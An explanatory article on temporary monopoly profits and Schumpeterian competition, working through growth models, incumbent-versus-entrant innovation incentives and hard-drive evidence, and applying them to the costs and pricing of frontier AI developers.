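# Temporary monopoly profits and Schumpeterian competition: why firms try to stay ahead of rivals, and what this means for AI developers

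## What a temporary monopoly profit is

A temporary monopoly profit is the extra profit a firm earns after it introduces something better and before its rivals copy or overtake it. Economists also call it Schumpeterian rent, after Joseph Schumpeter (1883–1950), an Austrian economist who built his account of capitalism around such profits. They are one explanation of why firms, including AI developers, spend so much to get ahead of one another, because the leading firm can charge more than its costs until the others catch up.

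### A worked example

Imagine a region where many workshops weave cloth by hand. The total cost of making a metre is $10. Any workshop that charged more would lose its customers to the others, so the price is also $10.

One firm then brings in power looms. Its marginal cost, the cost of making one more metre, is $4 in yarn, power and wages. The looms and the building are a fixed cost of $25,000 a year, however much cloth the firm makes. The owner could have earned $5,000 a year by putting the same money and time into another business of similar risk. Economists call that $5,000 normal profit and count it as a cost, because an owner who earned less would eventually leave the trade.

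Suppose the firm sells 10,000 metres of cloth a year, both while it is the only firm with the new looms and after other firms have installed them.

| | Alone with the looms | After rivals copy |
|---|---|---|
| Price per metre | $10 | $7 |
| Revenue | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| Yarn, power and wages | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Looms and building | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Normal profit | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Left over | $30,000 | $0 |

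The $30,000 left over in the first case is an economic rent, meaning income above what it takes to keep a firm (or a resource such as land) in its present use. The owner would have kept weaving without it. It is also a monopoly profit, since it exists only because nobody else can sell cloth so cheaply. Once others can, they undercut one another until the price reaches $7, the lowest at which a firm still covers all its costs. At that price an accountant would still report a profit of $5,000, but the rent would be gone.

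While the rent lasts, its size depends on how far the firm is ahead of its rivals. The pioneer's full cost is $7 a metre and the hand weavers' is $10, so the pioneer can keep up to $3 on each metre. If the hand weavers' cost were $8, it could keep only $1. A firm whose product has no close substitute can raise its price further, until another increase would lose it more profit from customers who leave than it would gain from those who stay.

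Even the competitive price of $7 is above the marginal cost of $4. If firms that already owned looms competed the price down to $4, none of them would recover any of the cost of the looms and the building, and a firm that foresaw this would never have bought them. The same problem applies to the cost of developing something new. Suppose the pioneer spent $60,000 on trials before its looms worked. Leaving interest aside, it needs two years of rent to recover that money, so if rivals catch up after one year, it loses $30,000. The rivals may have skipped most of the trials by watching the pioneer and learning from it.

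### Schumpeter's account of profit

The power loom example comes from Schumpeter's *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911, English edition 1934), though the dollar figures are not his. Kurz (2012) points out in *Schumpeter's New Combinations* that the German original has 1912 on its imprint.

Schumpeter began with an economy in which firms make the same goods in the same way every year. Unless they have a monopoly, their receipts just cover their costs. He included in those costs a wage for the owner's own work, rent for the owner's own land and a premium for risk, so nearly all of what people loosely call profit counts as a cost. Some actual businesses do earn a surplus over these costs, and he wanted to know where it comes from.

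Schumpeter argued that this profit comes from what he called new combinations, which put existing labour, land and materials to new uses. Examples are a new machine, a new product, a large factory where there had been only small shops, a cheaper source of raw material, and a market that nobody had yet supplied. He distinguished entrepreneurship from invention. An invention has no economic effect until someone puts it into practice, and the entrepreneur who does so need not have invented anything.

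In Schumpeter's loom example, one worker at a power loom weaves as much as six by hand. Introducing the looms yields a surplus only if three conditions hold. The extra cloth must not lower the price so far that the gain disappears. The loom must cost less per day than the wages of the five workers it replaces, after allowing for any fall in price. And the newcomer's own demand for labour and materials must not raise their cost enough to use up what remains. Any surplus goes to whoever introduced the looms, not to the inventor, and the loom builders receive only their cost price. Schumpeter added that the entrepreneur as such bears no risk, because whoever put up the money takes the loss if the venture fails.

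The profit then attracts competitors. New businesses install looms, old ones close, output grows and the price falls until it equals cost again. Schumpeter wrote that profit is "at the same time the child and the victim of development." He expected it to shrink over a longer or shorter period rather than vanish at once.

Schumpeter distinguished temporary entrepreneurial profit from surpluses that last. In his example, a planter who switches from sugar cane to cotton makes an entrepreneurial profit at first. If some surplus remains after competition has had its full effect, the land must be unusually good for cotton, or land in general must have become more valuable, and the lasting part is a return to land. Similarly, founding a trust that has no outside competitors to fear is an entrepreneurial act that earns a profit, but what the trust takes in year after year is monopoly revenue. Schumpeter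 reserved the word "rent" for lasting returns like the planter's and denied that entrepreneurial profit was a rent. The broader modern definition covers both, which is how entrepreneurial profit came to be called "Schumpeterian rent".

Three decades later, Schumpeter turned from the single innovator to the whole economic system in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942, third edition 1950). The book is the source of the phrase "creative destruction", his name for the process in which new products and methods displace old ones and end the profits earned on them. He complained that economists of his day studied how firms compete over the price of existing goods. He thought the competition that matters comes from new products, technologies and kinds of organisation, because it threatens a firm's existence, while a price cut only reduces its margin. A village shop, for example, has less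 to fear from another village shop than from a supermarket. He also thought that the mere threat of such competition restrains a firm that has no visible rival.

Schumpeter therefore concluded that hardly anyone would innovate if rivals could copy everything new immediately, so some practices that look like restrictions on competition, such as patents, secrecy, long contracts and high early prices, may make the investment possible. Economists still disagree about this conclusion. Schumpeter compared these practices to brakes, which let a car travel faster than it safely could without them. He granted that an innovator's profit may contain a real monopoly gain, but he thought a sole seller benefits less from high prices than from having time to plan and protection from sudden upsets in the market.

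Edward Mason, a Harvard colleague of Schumpeter's, identified the weak point in his argument in a 1951 critique, which McCraw (2012) reprints in part in *Joseph Schumpeter on Competition*. Schumpeter conceded that some restrictions do only harm, but he gave regulators little help in telling those from the useful ones. He also insisted on judging results over decades, and Mason pointed out that a government that took this literally could never act on a current case.

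### Three claims that often run together

People who cite Schumpeter tend to blend three claims: that innovation earns temporary profits, that firms innovate because they hope for these profits, and that large firms with market power innovate more than small ones. Someone can accept any one and doubt the others.

The claim that successful innovation earns temporary profits is the safest of the three, because it follows almost directly from the fact that copying takes time. But it holds only for innovations that work, and only under conditions like those in the loom example.

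The claim about motive is less certain, and Schumpeter qualified it. In *The Theory of Economic Development* he described people who want to found a private kingdom, people who want to win for the sake of winning, and people who enjoy making things. For the last two groups, money is mostly a measure of success, and he thought a society might in principle find other ways to motivate them. He also observed that profits are often far larger than needed to bring about the effort, and that salaried managers often do the same work for much less pay.

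Schumpeter believed that a small chance of a spectacular gain attracts more effort than the odds justify. In a passage that McCraw reprints, he pointed out that about half of American business corporations in the prosperous 1920s ran at a loss, broke even or earned so little that the effort would not have seemed worthwhile if they had known the results in advance. On this view, widespread losses are what one would expect when many firms compete for a few large prizes, so they are not evidence that the prizes are a weak incentive. Growth theorists later expressed the claim about motive in equations in which research spending depends on how long a lead is expected to last.

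The claim about large firms is the one most often called "the Schumpeter hypothesis", but McCraw argues that Schumpeter never held it. In 1911 Schumpeter wrote that new enterprises mostly come from new people while old businesses fade. By 1942 he credited big companies with much of the rise in living standards, but he added that "mere size is neither necessary nor sufficient" for their superiority. Mason read him as saying that innovation requires market power, a reading that McCraw calls a gross distortion.

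Mason's reading has some basis in the 1942 book, which says that large firms have access to better methods and that instant competition for every innovation would stop most progress. But a start-up needs protection from competition after innovating as much as a giant does, and this need doesn't imply that a firm already protected will try harder to innovate. Whether it will is an empirical question, and economists have published on both sides of it since the 1960s.

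### Profits that look similar

A firm can earn more than its costs for reasons that have little to do with being ahead of its rivals. The simplest way to tell these reasons apart is to ask what would end the profit.

If the weaver's profit comes only from having looms first, it ends when others install them. A patent delays this by giving its holder the legal right to exclude others from using an invention for a fixed term. Rivals who know how to build the loom must then wait for the term to end or pay to use the invention. A patent does not protect against a different and better machine, or create demand for the cloth. Schumpeter left patents out of his loom example, which shows that he did not think temporary profit depended on them.

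A network monopoly comes from having many customers already. A telephone system is worth more to each subscriber the more people it connects, so a newcomer with equally good telephones but no subscribers has little to offer. A firm may win this kind of monopoly by innovating and keep it long after rivals have matched its product, so a profit that began as temporary in Schumpeter's sense can become lasting.

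Firms can seek rents through politics without innovating. A weaver who persuades the government to ban imported cloth, or to license only one mill, earns a rent for as long as the favour lasts. Customers get nothing better, and whatever the weaver spends on persuasion produces no cloth. Schumpeter traced the English-speaking world's hatred of monopoly to the privileges that the English Crown granted in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. He also thought that a lasting monopoly could hardly survive without the support of public authority, a view that leaves little room for network monopolies.

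Firms often combine several of these. A company may start with a better product, patent part of it, build a network of users and then lobby for rules that favor it. Its accounts will show the combined profit as a single figure.

### What an AI model costs, and who sells the best ones

Large AI models that write text and computer code have a cost structure much like the loom firm's, but with a far larger up-front cost. That cost is training, which builds the model and corresponds to the $60,000 of trials. The developer pays it once for each model, before the first sale. Inference, which means running the finished model for users, corresponds to the $4 of yarn, power and wages because it uses computing time and electricity on every request.

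As another invented example, suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training, sells ten trillion tokens of output a month (tokens are the small pieces into which a model breaks text) and earns $20 more than its inference cost on every million tokens. It recovers the training cost in five months. If a rival matches the model after three months and the margin drops to $10, recovery takes seven months in total. If the margin drops to zero instead, the developer never recovers the remaining $400 million.

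Tokens are also the unit of sale. OpenAI charges separately for input, which is the material a customer sends in, and output, which includes the answer. It charges less for input that the system has recently stored. On Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, a million tokens cost $8 as input and $40 as output, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same, also down from $10 and $50, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on the day of its release (Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). Google Cloud lists Gemini 4 Argon at $4 and $20 from 1 December 2026, after a promotion at half those prices. A job with 200,000 tokens of input and 50,000 of output therefore costs $3.60 on Anthropic's or OpenAI's model, and $1.80 on Google's if it uses as many tokens.

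A lower price per token may well not make a job cheaper, because models differ in how many tokens they use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results from fewer tokens. Willison has each new model draw a pelican on a bicycle. At the highest effort setting, the drawing cost 89 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra and 63 cents with its predecessor, even though Astra's price per token is lower. At the next setting down, it cost 18 cents with Astra and 34 cents with its predecessor. These are single drawings, but they show that the price per token alone doesn't determine what a job costs. Readers also can't tell from a price list how much of the $40 is rent, since that depends on the seller's inference and training costs.

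A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available. As of December 2026, the leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) compete with them. Both released new models in the same July week as OpenAI, according to Euronews' *OpenAI, Meta and xAI unleash flurry of new AI models this week* (2026).

Which of them is ahead depends on the task. In Anthropic's own comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a coding test, against 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 53.9% to Fable's 51.4%. GPT-6 Astra is no longer OpenAI's top model, since GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it on 17 November.

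## How the expected length of a lead sets research spending

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built a mathematical model of a whole economy on Schumpeter's claim that firms innovate because they hope for temporary profits. They recall starting it at MIT in the autumn of 1987 (Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt, 2013, *What Do We Learn From Schumpeterian Growth Theory?*), and they published it in 1992. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) gave them half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics "for the theory of sustained growth through creative destruction".

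Economists call this kind of model a quality ladder. Each rung is a better version of a product, and the firm on the top rung earns a monopoly profit until another firm climbs above it. Firms spend more on reaching the top when they expect to stay there longer, but the more they spend, the sooner one of them displaces the leader. The balance between these two effects determines how much firms invest in research, according to the Nobel Prize's background paper for general readers, *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025).

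### The profit from being one step ahead

In Aghion and Howitt's original model, each innovation improves the whole economy at once. *Quality Ladders in the Theory of Growth* (Grossman and Helpman, 1989) instead gives each product its own series of quality improvements. This version yields the simplest formula for the leader's margin, the share of the price left after marginal cost.

Suppose the leader's product is g times as good as the next best, in the sense that customers value one unit of it as much as g units of the other. Both products cost $10 a unit to make. The rival can't sell below $10 for long, so customers will stay with the leader as long as it charges less than g times $10. At g = 1.5, the leader can charge just under $15 and keep $5 of it, a margin of 33%. At g = 1.1, it can charge $11 and keep $1, a margin of 9%. In general:

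margin = 1 − 1/g

This price stops rising once g is large enough. Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1994), in *Quality Improvements in Models of Growth*, point out that a leader far enough ahead can ignore its rival and charge what a firm with no competitors would. If that price is $20, a leader with g = 3 will charge $20, even though its rival couldn't undercut it profitably unless it charged more than $30. Its margin is then 50%, compared with the 67% the formula would give.

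Grossman and Helpman also assume that customers spend a fixed total on each product. The firm one rung down sells nothing. If customers spend $12 billion a year and g is 1.5, the leader's annual profit is a third of that, or $4 billion.

### What a lead is worth

A profit of $4 billion a year is worth much more if it lasts ten years than if it lasts six months. Aghion and Howitt express this with the interest rate, r, and the rate at which someone overtakes the leader, a. If a is 2, someone overtakes the leader twice a year on average, so the average lead lasts six months.

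Imagine an investor who owns the leading firm, which is worth V. Each year the investor collects the profit but also runs the risk of losing V when a better product appears. That expected loss is a × V. What remains has to equal the interest that the same money would earn elsewhere:

r × V = profit − a × V

Rearranging gives the value of a lead:

V = profit / (r + a)

The overtaking rate therefore works like an addition to the interest rate. Barro and Sala-i-Martin reach the same formula by calculating the value of a lead of each possible length and averaging those values, weighted by each length's probability.

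With a profit of $4 billion a year and an interest rate of 10%, the values are:

| Overtakings per year (a) | Average length of a lead | Value of a lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Forever | $40 billion |
| 0.1 | 10 years | $20 billion |
| 0.5 | 2 years | $6.7 billion |
| 1 | 1 year | $3.6 billion |
| 2 | 6 months | $1.9 billion |
| 4 | 3 months | $1.0 billion |

At a 10% interest rate, a lead that lasts ten years on average is worth half as much as a permanent one, because the yearly chance of being overtaken adds as much to the denominator as the interest rate does. The interest rate hardly matters when leads are short. Cutting it from 10% to 5% would double the value of a permanent lead from $40 billion to $80 billion, but would raise the value of a lead that lasts a year on average only from $3.6 billion to $3.8 billion.

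A firm can also make up for a small lead by keeping it longer. If its product is only 10% better than the next best, its profit on the same $12 billion of sales is about $1.1 billion a year. If it stays ahead for five years on average, the lead is worth $3.6 billion, the same as a 50% lead that lasts one year on average.

The formula doesn't depend on what ends the profit, so a could include copying as well as overtaking. In Grossman and Helpman's model, though, nobody would pay to copy a product, because the price war that followed would leave no profit to cover the cost of copying. Leads in that model therefore end only when someone makes a better product, unlike in Schumpeter's loom example, where copying ends the lead.

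### How much research the prize attracts

To find out how much research firms will do, Aghion and Howitt compare what a researcher costs with what the research is expected to bring in. In their model, people can either make goods for a wage or try to invent the next product. If research paid better on average, more people would move into it, and if it paid worse, some would leave. So in equilibrium:

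cost of research for a year = chance of success in that year × V

Economists call this the research arbitrage condition. V here is the value of the *next* lead, the one the researcher hopes to win.

Suppose a research team costs $100 million a year and succeeds at a rate of 0.05 a year, or once every 20 years on average. Each success then costs $2 billion on average. A lead earns $4 billion a year in profit, as before.

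With 20 teams at work, someone overtakes the leader once a year on average, and a lead is worth $3.6 billion. Each team costs $100 million and has an expected return of about $180 million, so more teams enter. With 40 teams, someone overtakes the leader twice a year on average, and a lead is worth $1.9 billion. The expected return falls to $95 million, which is less than a team costs. Entry stops at 38 teams, where a lead is worth $2 billion and the expected return equals the cost.

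Those 38 teams spend $3.8 billion a year competing for a position that earns $4 billion a year. The remaining $0.2 billion is the ordinary 10% return on a firm worth $2 billion. The leader's profits are large, but on average the contestants as a group earn no more than a normal return.

In this simple version, a bigger prize makes leads shorter but doesn't change their value. Suppose the profit doubles to $8 billion a year. More teams enter until a lead is again worth $2 billion, because that is still what a success costs. The number of teams rises from 38 to 78, and the average lead shrinks from a little over six months to about three.

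This response is weaker in the full model, because researchers come from a limited workforce and a bigger prize also raises their wages. The effects still go in the same direction. Aghion and colleagues show that research rises if researchers become more productive, if each innovation is a larger step, or if the workforce grows. It falls if the interest rate rises or if customers become more sensitive to price, which cuts the leader's profit.

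The overtaking rate that matters to a research team today is the rate that will apply after it succeeds, because rivals' work from then on shortens the lead it hopes to win. Rivals' earlier work does the team no harm in this model, since its chance of success depends only on its own effort, and if someone else succeeds first, it can start work on the next rung.

Aghion and Howitt (1990), in *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction*, the working-paper version of the 1992 article, therefore concluded that expecting a lot of research in the future can discourage research now. In the example above, suppose everyone believes the next breakthrough will set off a burst of research in which the leader is overtaken three times a year. The next lead would then be worth about $1.3 billion. Because a success costs $2 billion, nobody tries for it, and without that breakthrough the burst of research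 never happens.

Research may also get harder as products improve. Barro and Sala-i-Martin let the cost of a successful innovation rise with each improvement. If profits grow as fast as that cost, research spending keeps rising but the average lead stays the same length. If the cost grows faster than profits, progress slows.

In the model, a larger market makes each innovation more profitable at no extra research cost, so larger economies should grow faster. Barro and Sala-i-Martin acknowledge that comparisons between countries don't support this prediction. They suggest that a country may be the wrong unit to compare, because ideas cross borders and an inventor with international patents can sell worldwide.

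### Too much research or too little

We can also use Aghion and Howitt's model to work out whether competition for leads produces the amount of research that is best for society. The answer depends on three differences between what an innovator gains and what everyone gains.

Two effects make firms spend too little on research. Customers usually get more from a better product than they pay for it, and the innovator doesn't collect the difference. Later innovators also build on the new product (a knowledge spillover), so it stays useful long after its inventor stops earning anything from it.

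The third difference makes research spending too high. Part of the innovator's profit is taken from the previous leader, and for society that part is only a transfer, not a gain. Aghion and Howitt call this the business-stealing effect. Because of it, a firm may spend heavily to capture a large profit even when its product is only slightly better than the one it displaces.

Here is an example in which these effects can go either way. Suppose an improvement gives customers an extra benefit of $0.5 billion a year beyond what they pay, and that the benefit is permanent because every later product builds on it. At an interest rate of 10%, it is worth $5 billion. The innovator also takes over the old leader's profit of $4 billion a year, but total profits in the industry don't change. (When the improvement is small, this requires the old leader to withdraw. If it stayed and cut its price, the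 newcomer would earn less and customers would gain more.)

So society gains $5 billion, before subtracting the cost of the research. The innovator's gain depends on the length of the lead:

- If leads last one year on average, the innovator gains $3.6 billion. A research project that costs $4.5 billion won't go ahead, although society would benefit from it.
- If leads last ten years on average, the innovator gains $20 billion. A project that costs $10 billion will go ahead, although society loses $5 billion by it.

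The two gains are equal when leads last about 17 months. With shorter leads firms do too little research of this kind, and with longer ones they may do too much.

The size of the improvement matters as well. Grossman and Helpman derive both the rate of innovation that the market produces and the rate that would be best for consumers:

market rate = (1 − 1/g) × N − r/g

best rate = N − r/ln g

N is the number of improvements per year that each product would get if the whole workforce did research, and ln is the natural logarithm. Take N = 0.3 and r = 10%, which are invented values. The formulas then give these rates for three sizes of step:

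| Size of each step (g) | Market: improvements per century | Best: improvements per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 10 | 15.6 |
| 10 | 26 | 25.7 |

With these values, firms do too little research when each step is between about 1.43 and 8.6. They do too much when steps are larger than that, or smaller but still large enough for firms to do any research. The shortfall at g = 2 is much bigger than either excess.

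The excess arises at small steps because innovations should then be rare. A leader would normally keep its profit for a long time, so a challenger has a lot to take. At very large steps, the profit that changes hands grows in proportion to g − 1, while the benefit to customers grows only with ln g, which rises much more slowly. This second result depends on how Grossman and Helpman measured consumers' satisfaction, so I put less weight on it than on the general point that the sign can change.

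In Barro and Sala-i-Martin's model, an innovator counts the profit it takes from its predecessor as a gain, which makes research look more attractive than it should. It also ignores the profit that its successors will earn from the knowledge it created, which makes research look less attractive. These two errors are almost the same size, but the innovator takes its predecessor's profit now and loses its own later, so after discounting, the net effect is too much research. Monopoly pricing has the opposite effect, because buyers purchase less of an expensive new product, which reduces the reward for inventing it. Without government intervention, total research spending can be too high or too low.

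In principle, two policies together would correct both problems. The government would subsidise purchases of the new product, and each innovator would compensate the firm it displaced for the lost profit. The innovator could expect the same compensation from whichever firm later displaced it. Barro and Sala-i-Martin doubt that this would be practical where officials can't easily judge how much better a new product is. They also note that banning outsiders from research would have the same effect as compensation, since a leader that replaces its own product bears the lost profit itself. But they think such a ban would probably make things worse unless the government had already dealt with monopoly pricing.

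Business stealing is strongest where new products replace old ones. Grossman and Helpman compare their quality-ladder model with one in which new products add to the variety on sale and older ones survive. In the variety model, the benefit to customers that the innovator doesn't capture exactly offsets the profit that other firms lose. Only the knowledge spillover remains, so the market always does too little research.

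### The assumptions that matter most

In the model, everyone buys the best product, so there is one leader at a time and an overtaken firm loses all its profit at once. Many markets are less extreme. The leading AI developers, for example, are ahead on different tasks, and a customer may stay with a supplier that has fallen slightly behind. Suppose an overtaken firm could still earn $1 billion a year from customers who stayed. Being ahead would then add only $3 billion a year to its profit. With one overtaking a year, the advantage would be worth $2.7 billion instead of $3.6 billion, so firms would have less reason to spend on research.

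Innovations also arrive at random, at a rate that depends only on current research. A team that has worked for ten years is no closer to success than one that has just started, and a leader that has been ahead for five years can expect the same additional time in the lead as a new leader. This makes the mathematics much easier, and it means that leads vary widely around their average length. If the average is one year, about 22% of leads end within three months and about 5% last more than three years, so a single long lead is weak evidence that overtaking has become rare.

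The assumption is less plausible where research builds up gradually. If firms can see that one of them is close to a breakthrough, the others may give up or work harder, and the value of a lead will depend on how far behind the others are. The basic model can't represent this behaviour, because in it a challenger needs only one success to go from having nothing to leading the market.

Finally, outsiders do all the research in the basic model, because a leader that improved its own product would replace a profit it already had, while an outsider would gain the whole profit. In reality, leaders do a lot of research. Barro and Sala-i-Martin show that this need not change the overall pace. If leaders can do research somewhat more cheaply than outsiders, they do all of it, but they must do enough to keep outsiders from entering. The value of a lead still depends on how much research outsiders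 would be willing to do.

That result requires outsiders to be able to enter. Aghion's Nobel lecture, *The Economics of Creative Destruction* (2025), described a contradiction at the centre of the theory. The prospect of monopoly profits motivates innovators, but a successful innovator can use those profits to block the next one. In the formula, a leader that keeps rivals out lowers a and makes its own lead more valuable without improving anything. In a discussion reported in Stockholm School of Economics' *Nobel laureates discuss creative destruction and the future of growth at SSE*, Aghion called AI "a fantastic source of growth", but warned that it would become a barrier to growth if a few large firms monopolised it and discouraged others from entering.

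## Whether the leader or the challenger has more reason to innovate

In the basic growth model, outsiders do all the research because a leader that innovated would only replace a profit it already earns. Economists disagree about how far this holds outside the model. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) defines a firm's incentive to innovate as the profit it would earn if it innovated minus the profit it would earn if it didn't. Without innovating, an outsider with no existing business would earn nothing, while the leader's profit would depend on what happened to its existing business.

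The three best-known models make different assumptions about what happens if a monopolist does not innovate. Kenneth Arrow assumed in 1962 that it would keep its present profit. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery assumed in 1982 that a rival would get the innovation instead. Jennifer Reinganum assumed in 1983 that a rival might get it, at a date nobody could predict.

### A secure monopolist gains only the difference

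*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) compares two industries that could use the same cost-saving invention. In one, a monopolist makes the product and nobody else can invent. In the other, many firms compete, and an inventor charges them a royalty on every unit they make with the new method. The royalty can't exceed the saving per unit, because the firms could go back to the old method.

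Suppose cloth costs $10 a metre to make. Customers buy 6,000 metres a year at a price of $10, and 1,000 fewer for each dollar added to the price. Competing mills would charge $10 and earn no rent. A monopolist would charge $13, sell 3,000 metres and earn $9,000. A cheaper method then has these values:

| New cost per metre | Monopolist's new profit | Monopolist's gain | Outside inventor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
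| $9 | $12,250 | $3,250 | $6,000 |
| $7 | $20,250 | $11,250 | $18,000 |
| $2 | $49,000 | $40,000 | $49,000 |

If the new cost is $7, the inventor collects $3 on each of 6,000 metres. The monopolist makes less cloth, so it saves $3 on fewer metres, and it was already earning $9,000.

If the new cost is $2, the most profitable price for the new cloth is $9, which is below the old cost, so nobody using the old method can compete. Economists call such an innovation drastic. The monopolist and the outside inventor would both earn $49,000 from it, but the monopolist would give up its old $9,000 and so gain only $40,000. The French economist Jean Tirole later named this weaker incentive the replacement effect.

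Arrow proved that, under these assumptions, the outsider always gains more than the monopolist. The difference in dollars grows with the size of the invention until it equals the monopolist's old profit, but the ratio between the two gains is greatest for small inventions. In the example, a very small saving is worth almost twice as much to the outsider as to the monopolist, while the cut to $2 is worth only 1.2 times as much.

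Arrow assumed a monopolist protected by barriers that keep out everyone else, including inventors. He wrote that a temporary monopoly that newcomers can challenge with their own innovations is closer to his competitive case. His result therefore doesn't apply directly to the temporary leaders that Schumpeter described. Arrow also conceded that a monopolist might find it easier to keep others from gaining the benefits of an invention, which would strengthen its incentive to innovate.

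New products complicate the comparison further because a firm may want to keep selling the old product alongside the new one, whereas a firm that finds a cheaper way of making cloth has no reason to keep using the old way. Gilbert explains that a monopolist selling both products can charge more to customers who will pay more, while an outsider with only the new product has to compete against the old one. In the model in *Product Innovation Incentives*, a monopolist has more reason to innovate than a firm that would face a rival selling the old product, provided the new product is better.

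### A threatened monopolist defends its whole profit

In Gilbert and Newbery's model, a monopolist and one potential entrant compete for the patent on a new technology, and the firm that spends more on research gets it, as in an auction.

Suppose the monopolist would earn $100 million over the life of the patent if it remained alone. If the entrant wins, the two firms compete and earn $35 million each. The entrant therefore gains $35 million by winning and won't bid more than that. The monopolist loses $65 million if the entrant wins, so it can bid slightly over $35 million and keep its monopoly.

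The monopolist can bid more because competition reduces the industry's total profit. One seller earns $100 million, but two earn only $70 million between them, and this $30 million drop equals the difference between the two firms' highest bids. If the innovation were drastic, the entrant would become a monopolist and the old firm would earn nothing, so both would bid the same amount.

Economists use the term "preemption" for this kind of early investment to block a rival. The monopolist in the example does not have to use what it has bought. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) point out that preemption can lead to shelving, in which the owner of a patent neither uses it nor licenses it to anyone. The same reasoning applies to anything else a rival needs that one firm can buy up, such as scarce computing capacity.

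The result depends on several assumptions that Gilbert lists, and a small change to the example can reverse it. Suppose there are two patents, either of which would let the entrant in. To keep the entrant out, the monopolist has to buy both, at slightly over $35 million each. The total, just over $70 million, is more than the $65 million it is defending, so it does better to let the entrant in.

The result also changes if there are already several sellers. Suppose three firms earn $20 million each, and a fourth would reduce that to $13 million each. The newcomer would gain $13 million by entering, while each existing firm would lose $7 million. No single existing firm would outbid the newcomer, even though together they would lose $21 million. Gilbert cites a 1985 proof by John Vickers that a newcomer can have the stronger incentive in such an industry if the new technology is only slightly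 better.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, argued that the monopolist loses its advantage if the winner can sell the patent. An entrant that won would accept anything over $35 million to stay out, and the monopolist would pay up to $65 million. If they settled on $50 million, winning would be worth $50 million to either firm, and whichever did research more cheaply would win. But a competition authority might block the sale because it would restore a monopoly, in which case the monopolist would again have more reason to bid.

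### When nobody knows who will succeed first

Even the firm that spends the most on research may not make a discovery. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, working paper 1982, journal article 1983) therefore assumes that research spending only raises a firm's chance of success at each moment. Until some firm succeeds, the incumbent keeps earning its old profit, which the challenger doesn't have. The incumbent can expect that profit to last a little longer if it slows its own research slightly.

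How much this matters depends on how soon the rival is likely to succeed. Suppose the old product earns $1 billion a year, the interest rate is 10%, and a drastic innovation is worth $20 billion to whoever makes it. The formula for the value of a lead gives the value of the old profit while it lasts. The table compares making the discovery today with never making it:

| Rival's average time to success | Value of the old profit | Incumbent's gain | Challenger's gain |
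|---|---|---|---|
| Never succeeds | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $20 billion |
| 10 years | $5.0 billion | $15.0 billion | $20 billion |
| 2 years | $1.7 billion | $18.3 billion | $20 billion |
| 3 months | $0.2 billion | $19.8 billion | $20 billion |

The top row is Arrow's case. In every row the incumbent gains less than an otherwise identical challenger, so it spends less on research. But the difference nearly disappears when a rival is about to succeed, because the incumbent will soon lose its old profit whatever it does.

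Reinganum's *Innovation and Industry Evolution* extends the analysis to many challengers and a series of drastic innovations. In the model, every challenger spends more on innovation than the current leader, so a temporary monopolist soon loses its place.

An incumbent monopolist can invest more than an entrant when the innovation is not drastic. If the old product remains a close substitute for the new one, the monopolist loses more from a successful entry than the entrant earns, as in Gilbert and Newbery's auction. Gilbert reports numerical examples in which discovery is as uncertain as in Reinganum's model, yet the incumbent invests at more than twice the entrant's rate, so uncertainty alone doesn't determine who invests more.

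### Evidence from hard disk drives

An incumbent can have reasons to delay innovation and to hurry it at the same time. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured both in the hard disk drive industry, which management scholars often use as an example of newcomers displacing established firms. He concluded that cannibalisation, also called the replacement effect, explains at least 57% of the difference in innovation between incumbents and entrants. Cannibalisation occurs when a firm's new product takes sales from its old one.

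In a 2013 working paper with the same title, Igami used trade reports that cover 178 manufacturers over 23 years. The industry moved through five sizes of disk, from 14 inches down to 2.5. Only about half of the firms that made one size moved to the next, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers. Igami focused on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, because both sizes went into desktop computers and competed directly.

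Sales records don't show why a firm waited. Igami therefore built a model of the industry and fitted it to the data, an approach that economists call structural estimation:

1. He used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between the two sizes. This determines how much a firm's new drives cut into sales of its old ones.
2. He inferred production costs by assuming that each firm chose its output to maximise profit. He could then calculate what a firm would earn with any number of competitors.
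3. He searched for the one-off costs of adopting the new drive that best explained which firms adopted it, waited or left the industry each year. The model's firms look ahead and take one another's likely choices into account.

He then reran the model, removing one influence at a time. He measured delay as the share of entrants that had adopted the new drive minus the share of incumbents that had, averaged over the first half of the period.

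| Version of the model | Incumbents' delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 10.3 |
| No cannibalisation | 5.3 |
| No preemption | 16.5 |
| Equal adoption costs | 51.7 |

In one version of the study, Igami removed cannibalisation by splitting each incumbent into two independent businesses, one for old drives and one for new, and the delay fell by about half. In another, he removed preemption by having firms ignore the effect of their own choices on rivals, and the delay grew by more than half. By this measure, preemption shortened the delay slightly more than cannibalisation lengthened it.

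The model's estimates also suggest that incumbents hurried to adopt 3.5-inch drives while they could still preempt rivals. Their yearly chance of adopting peaked at 37% in 1988 and then fell to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making the drives, and another could hardly expect to recover its costs.

Igami's cost estimates count against the common explanation that large, old firms are bad at new things. Incumbents' estimated cost of adopting the new drives was less than half of entrants'. When Igami gave both groups the same cost in his model, at most two incumbents at a time made the new drives. However, the entrants' figure includes the cost of setting up in the industry, most of which they could recover by leaving. Igami acknowledged that entrants might still have been better at the innovation itself.

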